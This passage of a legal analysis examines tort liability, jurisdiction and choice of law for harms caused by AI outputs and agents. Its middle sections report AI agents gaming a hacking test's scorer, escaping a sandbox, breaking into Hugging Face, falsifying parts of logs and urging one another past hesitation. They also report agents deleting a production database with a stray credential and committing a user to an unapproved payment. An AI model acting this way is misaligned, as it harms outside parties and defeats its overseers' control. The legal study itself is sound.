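The loss of the directive matters less for physical injury, because the Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help with evidence and causation. It gives no such help to people who lose money or suffer damage to their reputation.

Anyone whose reputation is damaged has some alternatives. A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement even without proof that the company was at fault, as the Munich ruling against Google showed. Section 824 of the Civil Code allows damages for false statements of fact that endanger someone's credit or livelihood, if the speaker should have known they were untrue. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and lets individuals claim for financial loss and distress when a company breaks that law. A doctor whom a chatbot falsely calls a convict could try all three, but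 a company with the same complaint could not use data protection law.

The abandoned directive would have been of limited use to either of them. Its presumption linked a company's fault to the AI system's output. In a reputation case, the false sentence is usually visible, but the claimant would still have had to prove that it drove customers away, which is the hard part.

The directive would have done even less for the bank customer's cousin, who bought shares because of the assistant's wrong figure. It might have helped the cousin show that the bank's carelessness caused the error, but it would not have created a duty to protect the cousin's money.

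## AI agents that act outside their assigned task

In most of the cases so far, the output did harm after a person used it. A customer posted a tip, an investor trusted a figure, or an attacker followed advice. An AI agent can act on its own output and cause harm without a user, editor or criminal making any choice in between. The company behind it then has fewer people to blame, but it can argue that the agent did something nobody asked it to do.

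### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known weakness and has to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to see what the models could do without them. It ran the agents in a closed environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

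According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one test, and some of the tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, began exchanging messages, and left the test environment. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

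Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 taking part in the attack. They came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

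The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained some internal data and login credentials. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used other people's accounts on four other services. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

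### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI's technical report also lists earlier warnings:

- In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using internet access it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline and made repairs.
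- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, but that is a poor defence to a negligence claim. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and a court would ask how a reasonable company would have understood all the warnings together. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the warnings should have led to an earlier response.

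The warnings are less damning than they look in a list, because they concerned OpenAI's own network and the staff who repaired the system had some reason to think they had fixed the problem. But in May, agents in an unrelated training run used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but the May incident makes it harder to argue that Hugging Face was an unforeseeable victim.

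### The lawsuits

In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more information from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). The coalition blames the attack on a failure to test the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first suit over the attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

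One of the two obstacles LASST faces is that California's unfair competition law, under which it is suing, requires it to have lost money or property itself. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this may be enough.

The harder obstacle is the knowledge requirement in the state's computer crime statute, which LASST says OpenAI broke. The statute covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else to. That is a stricter test than foreseeability, and OpenAI did not find out about the attack until it was over. LASST quotes agents whose written reasoning described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. But a court would have to treat that reasoning as OpenAI's own knowledge, as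 it might with an employee's, even though the agents are software. The June alert is better evidence of knowledge because people read it, though it did not concern Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares). Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That defence could also count against OpenAI, because a reasonable lab would plan for a problem that every lab has identified. But Bonta may need to prove more than predictability, because in *People v ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead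 paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard. No court appears to have ruled on either suit as of 6 December 2026.

Hugging Face itself does not appear to have sued. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). LASST's founder attributes Hugging Face's inaction to "structural reasons". A company whose business depends on AI developers may also see little benefit in suing one of the largest.

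If it did sue for negligence, the rule on pure economic loss might bar the claim, because its main cost was probably the work of investigating and repairing its systems. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away. But under the state and federal hacking laws, victims can recover the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in.

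Liability under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends partly on recklessness. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think that disabling safeguards on a capable model with some connection to outside networks could count as reckless. They compare this with *United States v Morris* (1991), in which a student released a program that spread between computers and did far more damage than he had planned. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the provision they rely on requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. Unlike Morris, who meant his program to enter other people's computers, OpenAI meant its agents to stay where they were. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

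### Whether the agent's choice is an intervening act

An intervening act can end a defendant's liability in negligence partly because people are responsible for their own free choices. When a stranger sets fire to spilled gasoline, the injured person can sue the stranger. An AI agent cannot be sued, so if its choice ended the developer's liability, the injured person would often have no one to sue. That alone does not show that the developer should remain liable, because a freak storm, which also cannot be sued, can end a defendant's liability.

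The risk standard gives a clearer answer. OpenAI had to contain these agents because agents that are good at hacking and instructed to hack might attack an outsider. They did, and since that attack was the danger that called for precautions, it is hard to see how it could relieve OpenAI of liability for failing to take them.

*Dorset Yacht* is the nearest precedent. The young offenders in that case took a yacht because they needed a boat to leave the island, and the agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find useful material there. Lord Diplock's narrow version of the duty protected only those whose property the boys were likely to damage while escaping. Even that version might cover Hugging Face, which hosts much of the industry's test data. A dentist whose appointment book the agents happened to access would have a weaker claim under it.

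An agent's act can still fall outside the risk that made its operator's conduct careless. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its work. The operator should not be liable for the article if its only carelessness was failing to cap the agent's spending, because spending caps are not meant to prevent harm to reputations. But if the operator carelessly let the agent publish without review, the article would fall within the risk, since review is meant to prevent that kind of harm.

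### California's AB 316

California has dealt with part of this problem by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on the statute to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

The statute bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. A defendant keeps its other defences and can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people, so OpenAI may still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected agents to do this. The two arguments are similar in practice, because an agent's autonomy is usually what makes its behaviour hard to foresee.

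A developer might argue that it could not have foreseen an agent's behavior, or that the agent is to blame because it acted autonomously. Courts could separate these arguments by asking whether the owner of an ordinary machine could make them. The owner of a boiler that exploded can argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw in the metal, but not that the boiler is to blame. Under this approach, a developer would need evidence about what it tested, what it found and what others in the field knew, and describing the system as autonomous would not strengthen its case.

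Under AB 316, a plaintiff also still has to prove the other parts of a claim, such as a duty of care or that a company acted "knowingly". The statute bars developers and users from the same defence, so it does not divide responsibility between them. OpenAI might question whether it helps LASST, because it refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

### Whether the first incident was foreseeable

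OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented". Hugging Face wrote, before it knew who was behind the attack, that the incident matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Both descriptions are true, since no AI system is known to have attacked another company this way before, but many people had predicted that one would.

Some of those people worked at OpenAI. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED that what happens when models cheat their way through the infrastructure around them "was one of the topics I was focused on" there (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). KQED also reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system, as a researcher had challenged it to do, and then went further than the researcher had asked.

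An AI model breaking into a stranger's computers is the kind of harm that a closed test environment exists to prevent. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to investigate a check that did not exist, but as in *Hughes*, the case of the paraffin lamp, the unusual way the harm came about should not affect liability.

OpenAI has a better argument about breach. It had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Testing how well a model can hack is also valuable, because a developer needs that knowledge to choose the right safeguards. Under Learned Hand's formula, giving up such tests would have been a very burdensome precaution.

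OpenAI had to switch off the safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' hacking ability, but it could have monitored the agents without affecting the measurement. It already used software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

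That admission is useful to a claimant, though not conclusive. The system OpenAI describes is the one it was using in late August, after weeks of studying the attack, so a claimant would need to show that the July version would also have caught the agents. How far AI monitors can be trusted is also in some doubt. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI tools the investigators used to read the logs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. But neither problem affects the alert of 27 June, because people had found the right test and let it continue.

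### Whether each disclosure makes the next one more foreseeable

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. This is a much more familiar kind of carelessness than OpenAI's, which was closer to building weak safeguards. By September, Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

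Meta had confirmed a milder failure in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal agent to help with a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer without permission. When the colleague followed the advice, company and user data was exposed for about two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

After the July disclosures, a developer that runs a hacking test would struggle to persuade a court that it did not expect capable agents to leave the test environment, or that it had no reason to check whether the environment was really offline. Anthropic's three incidents took place before anyone had published such a warning, so they should be treated like the first attack and do not show that a company ignored a warning.

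The disclosures matter less to a business that uses an agent for bookkeeping. OpenAI reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same hacking test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A reasonable business need not plan for its bookkeeping agent to launch a cyberattack. The developer cannot ignore the remaining risk so easily, because rare failures add up across all its customers.

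If courts treat each disclosure as notice, companies have a reason to keep quiet. METR and Redwood's investigators wrote that they were aware of this danger while drafting their report. California's frontier AI law does not remove the incentive, because it requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED. Courts can reduce this incentive in two ways. They count what a company knew privately against it as much as what it published, so silence helps only if the records never come out. In California, as in most American courts, a claimant also cannot use improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it, so OpenAI can add safeguards without giving claimants that proof.

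### Dividing fault in ordinary commercial use

OpenAI built, deployed and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could share the blame only with the maker of the flawed software. Most commercial accidents will involve more companies. An accident in April 2026 affected PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds. The agent came from another company, Cursor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude. It ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test copy of the system, found a credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete storage at Railway, which hosted the data. Railway later recovered the data.

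All four companies could have foreseen that a coding agent might delete something important. Yao objects to relying on general foreseeability because it can show that each company owed a duty of care, but a court cannot use it to divide the fault between them.

Yao would use the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find the step where the agent departed from its task. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, the user resembles a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent abandoned the user's goal for another, it resembles an employee who leaves work for private business, which lawyers call a "frolic", and the user is not responsible at all. In both cases, liability shifts towards the developer or deployer. Yao also expects agents to ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible,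 expensive or likely to affect outsiders.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but not the payment, so the companies that let the agent commit him to it without a spending limit or a confirmation step may be liable.

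PocketOS's agent also pursued its user's goal by means nobody had approved, and deleting a database is one of the least reversible actions in computing. Under Yao's approach, much of the fault would lie with whoever designed the agent to delete things without asking. PocketOS would bear some for leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Railway might bear some too, because a single command could destroy both the data and the backups.

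This is a sensible division, but it does not quite follow from the comparison with contractors. When a contractor is careless, the contractor pays. Yao moves that liability to the company that built the agent because there is no contractor to pay. That is a policy choice, and it has to be justified separately. The approach also depends heavily on logs. According to Kahn, OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the logs of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing, which helps less when logs have been falsified.

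The objection is right but has limited force, because American courts do not divide fault by foreseeability alone. Juries compare how risky each party's conduct was, what each party knew, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. Foreseeability helps in comparing what each party knew because it comes in degrees. Cursor and Anthropic had records of how often their products make destructive mistakes, while PocketOS had only a general idea that they might.

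Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that the law can assign responsibility as long as either the user controls what the system does or the developer can foresee its uses and harms, but that agents weaken both control and foreseeability at once. Their example is a system built to draft contracts that gradually takes on financial forecasting, so that it no longer has a fixed intended use. They also think that people and agents become so entangled in joint work that nobody can trace a result to either. In some sectors, they would replace the search for fault with forms of strict liability or no-fault compensation.

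The claim about tracing looks too strong, because investigators identified which agent started the main exchange of messages before the Hugging Face attack, and Crane could name the command that deleted the database. The point about intended use is better, but a developer can still foresee a good deal from an agent's access rather than its task. An agent that can only read a calendar cannot empty a bank account, whatever its task. Access is an imperfect guide too, since the agents in July and the one at PocketOS used credentials that nobody had meant to give them.

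The car rental businesses that could not see their bookings might recover nothing under negligence law, however a court divided the fault. They lost only money, and they had contracts with PocketOS but probably not with the other three companies.

### How people assign causation

In the United States, juries usually decide these questions, so it matters how ordinary people think about agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

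The second experiment varied how much the user had decided. The average ratings were:

| What happened | User: cause | AI: cause | User: foresight | AI: foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| User told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

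The largest change came when the AI chose the method. Whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference to the causal ratings. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose hacking. Participants rated the person above 90 for causation and the AI below 30, apparently because they expect a person to refuse.

The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer released the system even though its tests had shown that the system could attack banks. In the other, it released the system without running the tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for cause and blame in both versions, which suggests that jurors may blame a company that skips testing about as much as one that knew of the danger. Where a malicious user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the developer at 78 for causation,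 not significantly below the user's 86, and gave it the highest rating for foresight. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. A defence lawyer could use this by describing an agent as a long list of components from different suppliers.

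Participants rated a short story individually, without legal instructions or discussion, so their ratings are only a rough guide to verdicts. They could also assign any amount of blame to the AI, whereas a jury can make only people and companies pay. If jurors think the AI was mostly to blame, the judge will have to tell them what to do with the AI's share of the blame. AB 316 prevents a company from suggesting that nobody should pay for that share, but it does not specify who should.

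### When one company's agent misleads another's

Developers know that agents can mislead each other. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

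Suppose a tree-felling firm in California is working beside a footpath on a business estate. The estate's agent, which controls the gates, has closed the path. It later asks the firm's scheduling agent whether the work is finished. The scheduling agent sees that the booking has ended and replies, "Felling complete, open now", although the crew is running late. The estate's agent opens the gates, and a branch hits a jogger.

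The felling firm should expect a false all-clear to endanger passers-by. Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second)*, which covers physical harm caused by information given carelessly, the jogger need not have seen the message. The estate company will argue that the false message was an intervening act. But a gate needs careful control partly because people make mistakes about when it is safe to open, and a phone call to the crew would have prevented the accident. The developer of the estate's agent could have made it ask a person before opening a gate on another company's word. The scheduling agent's developer might also be at fault if it knew that its product often confuses the end of a booking with the end of a job, but this example assumes that the evidence does not show it knew.

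The harm was foreseeable to the other three, so foreseeability does not help the jury choose between them. Suppose it assigns 50% of the fault to the felling firm, 30% to the estate company and 20% to the developer of the estate's agent, and sets the damages at $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $200,000 for pain. In California, each defendant found at fault is liable for all of the first sum but only for its own share of the second. If the felling firm is bankrupt, the jogger can collect:

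- Medical bills and lost earnings: $400,000, from either of the other two
- Pain, from the estate company: 30% × $200,000 = $60,000
- Pain, from the developer: 20% × $200,000 = $40,000

The jogger receives $500,000 and is left $100,000 short because one of the companies cannot pay. The more companies a chain of agents involves, the more likely it is that one will be insolvent, uninsured or impossible to find.

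The division of fault would change with the wording of one message. If the scheduling agent had written "Booking ended at three", that would have been true, and the estate's agent would have been mostly at fault for treating it as permission. If the estate's agent had asked only "Can we open?", without mentioning the trees, some of the fault would shift the other way. If two employees disagreed about what they had said to each other, a jury would have to decide whom to believe, but here the messages should still exist, provided that both companies kept them.

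## Outputs that cross borders: which court and which law

The jogger was hurt in California and could sue there. The cleaner was in Belgium, the retailer whose assistant gave the bad advice was in Oregon, and the companies that built the software could be anywhere. Before anyone argues about carelessness or defects, the cleaner has to find a court with jurisdiction, or legal power, over each company. That court then has to decide which country's law governs the claim, since Belgian and American courts sometimes apply each other's law. Regulators may separately have to decide whether the EU AI Act bound a foreign company, even if nobody sues.

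Foreseeability has a different role in each of these decisions. American courts have held for decades that foreseeable harm in a place is not enough by itself to make a company answer a lawsuit there. Foreseeability mostly does not matter under the European rules on governing law, though it can help the maker of a product. The AI Act's provision on foreign companies does not mention foreseeability, but the European Commission now relies on foreseeability to interpret it.

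### How far American courts can reach

Anyone can sue a company in the state where it has its headquarters or is incorporated, which is why the families of the Canadian shooting victims could sue OpenAI in California. The US Constitution requires "minimum contacts" between the company and the state before a court in another state can hear a case.

In 1977 the Robinson family was moving from New York to Arizona when another car hit their Audi in Oklahoma, causing a fire that severely burned Kay Robinson and her two children. The family sued in Oklahoma. The defendants included the New York dealer that had sold the car and a distributor that supplied dealers in three north-eastern states. Nobody could show that any other car from either company had ever entered Oklahoma.

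In *World-Wide Volkswagen Corp. v. Woodson* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a car seller can foresee its cars crossing the country, but held that Oklahoma courts had no jurisdiction over the two sellers in the case. A company must have a connection with the state that should make it "reasonably anticipate being haled into court there". Otherwise a seller would have to defend itself wherever a buyer took its product, and could not manage the risk by buying insurance or leaving a state. The test is slightly circular, because what a company should anticipate depends on what courts decide. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought it unrealistic for car dealers to treat their cars' travels as none of their concern. That objection is stronger for AI-generated text, which a customer can send to another country in a second.

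Four years later, in *Calder v Jones* (1984), the court allowed an actress in California to sue a writer and an editor of the *National Enquirer* there, although both worked in Florida, because they had aimed the story at California and knew that it would hurt her there. On the same day, in *Keeton v Hustler*, it let a woman from New York sue a magazine in New Hampshire because the magazine regularly sold copies there, although these were less than 1% of the copies it sold. *Keeton* fits AI outputs better. If a chatbot invents a conviction for a doctor in Fresno, its developer regularly supplies answers to Californians but has not aimed anything at the doctor, whom nobody at the company had heard of.

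In 2001 an English company's metal-cutting machine severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. The company sold its machines in the United States through an independent distributor and attended trade shows in several states, but never in New Jersey, and perhaps only one of its machines had ended up there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case, but they disagreed about why. Four said that a company must target the state, and that predicting its goods will arrive there is not enough. The other two, including Justice Breyer, relied on older cases. Breyer asked what a targeting rule would mean for a company that "targets the world by selling products from its Web site".

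*Ford v Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) looked much like the Robinsons' case. Ford had first sold the cars outside Montana and Minnesota, and later owners brought them to those states, where the cars crashed. This time the plaintiffs could sue where the accidents happened, because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same models there. Ford's business in those states did not need to have caused the accidents, as long as the claims related to it. The car's journey was about equally foreseeable in both cases, so the results differed because of what each company did in the state where the accident happened.

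The leading decision on online conduct is the Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin bought sportswear on his phone in California. Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online checkouts for other businesses, allegedly put tracking software on the phone and sold a profile of him. Shopify conceded that it knew from its software that the phone was in California, but argued that it treated California like everywhere else. The court held that California could hear the case and overruled earlier decisions that had required a company to single out the state. A company's contacts with the state need only be its "own choice" and not accidental, even if it makes the same contacts nationwide.

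The court kept an older rule that a company can't be sued in a state merely because people there can read its website, but it is unclear how much protection that rule gives. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, offers a narrow reading of the decision, under which online retailers can be sued wherever they knowingly sell, and a broad one, which covers any site that puts even one cookie on a visitor's device. The dissenting judge, Consuelo Callahan, objected that companies would have to block all of a state's users to avoid its courts.

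After *Briskin*, a chatbot company that charges Californians for accounts and knows where they are would struggle to keep their claims out of California's courts. Someone who reads a copied answer there has a weaker argument for suing in California, because the company never contacted that reader and someone else brought the answer into the state, much as the buyers drove the Audi to Oklahoma in *World-Wide Volkswagen*.

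### European courts and the place of damage

The EU regulation known as Brussels Ia decides which member state's courts can hear a claim against a company based in the EU. The claimant can sue in the company's home country. For torts, Article 7(2) also allows a claim in "the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur". The Court of Justice has held since 1976 that this covers both the place where the company acted and the place where the damage happened. An injured person does not have to show that the company targeted their country. Brussels Ia applies a targeting test to consumers suing over a contract, who can sue at home if the business directed its activities there.

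Physical injury counts as damage in the place where the body was first harmed, so a cleaner who moves to Spain to recover cannot sue there as well. It is harder to determine where a financial loss occurred. In *VEB v BP* (2021), a shareholders' association claimed that BP had misled investors about an oil spill. The Court of Justice held that Dutch courts did not have jurisdiction just because the investors' accounts were in the Netherlands. BP had no legal duty to publish information for investors there, and the court wanted companies to be able to foresee where investors might sue them. The bank customer's cousin would face the same obstacle in a country where the cousin had an account but no other link.

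Damage to reputation can happen wherever people read a web page. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the Court of Justice held that claimants can sue for all their loss either where the publisher is based or in the country where they have their "centre of interests", usually where they live. They can also sue in any other member state where people can read the page, but only for the loss suffered there. The court thought the centre-of-interests option was fair to publishers, because a publisher knows whom it is writing about and can work out where that person's life is centred.

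In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), a Swedish trade association had put an Estonian company on an online blacklist and accused it of fraud. The Court of Justice held that a company's centre of interests is where it does most of its business, which for this company was apparently Sweden. It also held that only a court with power over the whole loss can order a correction or removal, since a web page cannot be corrected for one country alone. In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag* (2021), the Court added that claimants can sue in the courts of their centre of interests only if the page identifies them, directly or indirectly, because a publisher cannot otherwise predict who will sue.

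These rules assume that publishers know what they have published. A chatbot's false story about a named doctor identifies the doctor, so it probably passes the test from 2021, but the company will usually learn of the story only when the doctor complains. The story may also have appeared on only one person's screen, so the option of suing wherever people can read it may be of little use until somebody posts it.

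Brussels Ia leaves most claims against companies based outside the EU to each member state's own rules on jurisdiction. Belgian courts can hear a tort claim if the damage occurred in Belgium, whether or not the defendant expected it. But an Oregon judge can refuse to enforce a Belgian judgment if the Belgian court lacked proper power over the defendant, and would probably decide that by American standards. A federal statute goes further for defamation, requiring American courts to refuse to enforce a foreign judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the defendant would have lost in America too.

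### Which country's law applies

Once a court in the EU accepts a tort claim, the Rome II regulation normally determines which country's law applies, even if that country is outside the EU. Under Article 4, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences appeared. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead, and a court can depart from either rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. The choice of law under Article 4 does not depend on what the defendant could foresee. However, the court must take into account the safety rules in force where the defendant acted, so a company that followed them can at least use this as evidence of care.

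Article 5 has special rules for damage caused by a product. If the two sides live in different countries, the court applies the first of these laws that fits:

1. The law of the country where the injured person lived, if the product was marketed there.
2. The law of the country where the product was acquired, if it was marketed there.
3. The law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was marketed there.

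The law of the company's own country applies instead of the chosen law if the company could not reasonably foresee that this product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the country whose law was chosen. This exception is narrower than the foreseeability defence in negligence. To avoid Austrian law, a company that sells a medical chatbot in Austria has to show that it could not have expected anyone to sell such a chatbot there. Proving that nobody could have predicted the error, the patient or the injury is not enough.

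Rome II excludes defamation and invasions of privacy because the member states could not agree on a rule. Belgium lets the claimant choose between the law of the place where the defendant acted and the law of the place where the damage occurred, unless the defendant proves that it could not have foreseen damage in the latter. English courts generally require a claim over a foreign publication to succeed under both English law and the law of the place of publication. A doctor could therefore have a good claim in Brussels but none in London over the same chatbot story, even if people in both cities read it.

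Each U.S. state has its own approach to choosing which law applies. An Oregon statute normally applies the law of the place where the defendant acted, but applies the law of the place of injury if the defendant's activities made an injury there foreseeable and the injured person asks for that law.

### Output "used" in the EU

Article 2(1)(c) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Recital 22* describes the same rule as covering output "intended to be used in the Union". It explains that a European company might otherwise avoid the Act by having a contractor abroad process its data with a high-risk system and send back the results.

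*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, by Hickman and Harper, gives the example of a British design company that uses an AI tool to make a logo for a business in Morocco. The business later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. The designer is now subject to the AI Act if use in the EU is enough, even if its contract forbade that use, but not if intention is required. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the literal reading is a real risk for companies that never planned to do business in Europe.

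Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, traces the mention of intent to the European Parliament's draft, where it was part of a binding provision before negotiators moved it to the recital. Bartylla would decide where output is "used" in stages:

- If the system controls a physical place, such as the cooling in a server farm, its output is used in that place.
- If another EU law covers the same activity and similar risks, as data protection law often does, that law's own territorial limits should apply.
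- In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is.

Bartylla doubts that intention changes much, because a provider usually does not know what happens to its system's output. The relevant intention would have to be that of the deployer or user, who nearly always knows where they are using the output. The provider would then be responsible for someone else's decision, so Bartylla would exempt providers that took all reasonable steps to keep their output out of the EU. This limit is sensible, but it is not in the Act, so courts would have to derive it from the general principle of proportionality.

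Official guidance has moved towards foreseeability, but only for the duties to label AI content and tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself impose those duties on a foreign provider that has not supplied its system in the EU. A foreign deployer is covered if it "itself foresees" that people will use the output in the EU, as when it posts a deepfake on the open internet, but not if the output reaches the EU through channels that it could not foresee or control.

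The British designer would probably be safe on this approach. The guidance is less clear for a deployer that could have foreseen European use but did not consider it, because "itself foresees" suggests actual knowledge while "unforeseeable" suggests an objective test. Market surveillance authorities may still treat a foreign provider's output as breaking the Act, even when the duties do not bind the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what "used in the Union" means. A foreign company whose software ranks job applicants faces much greater potential losses than the designer and cannot safely assume that the same reading will apply to the high-risk rules.

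### The cleaner's claims

Suppose the cleaning firm is Belgian, and the general-purpose model behind the retailer's assistant comes from a California developer that also sells the model in Belgium.

| Company | Courts that could hear the claim | Governing law in a Belgian court | Does the AI Act apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | Oregon and Belgium | Belgian law in negligence, unclear in product liability | Only if a stray copy counts as use in the EU |
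| Model developer | California and Belgium | Belgian law | Yes, because it sells the model in the EU |
| Cleaning firm | Belgium | Belgian law | Yes, because it is a deployer in the EU |

The retailer has the most room to dispute jurisdiction. A Belgian court could hear the claim because the cleaner was injured there, but the judgment would be hard to enforce in Oregon because the retailer sold nothing in Belgium. A customer copied its answer and took it there, as the Robinsons took the Audi to Oklahoma. The cleaner would do better to sue in Oregon, where the court clearly has jurisdiction. The retailer might then ask the judge to send the case to Belgium as a more convenient place to hear it, but it would normally have to accept the Belgian court's jurisdiction.

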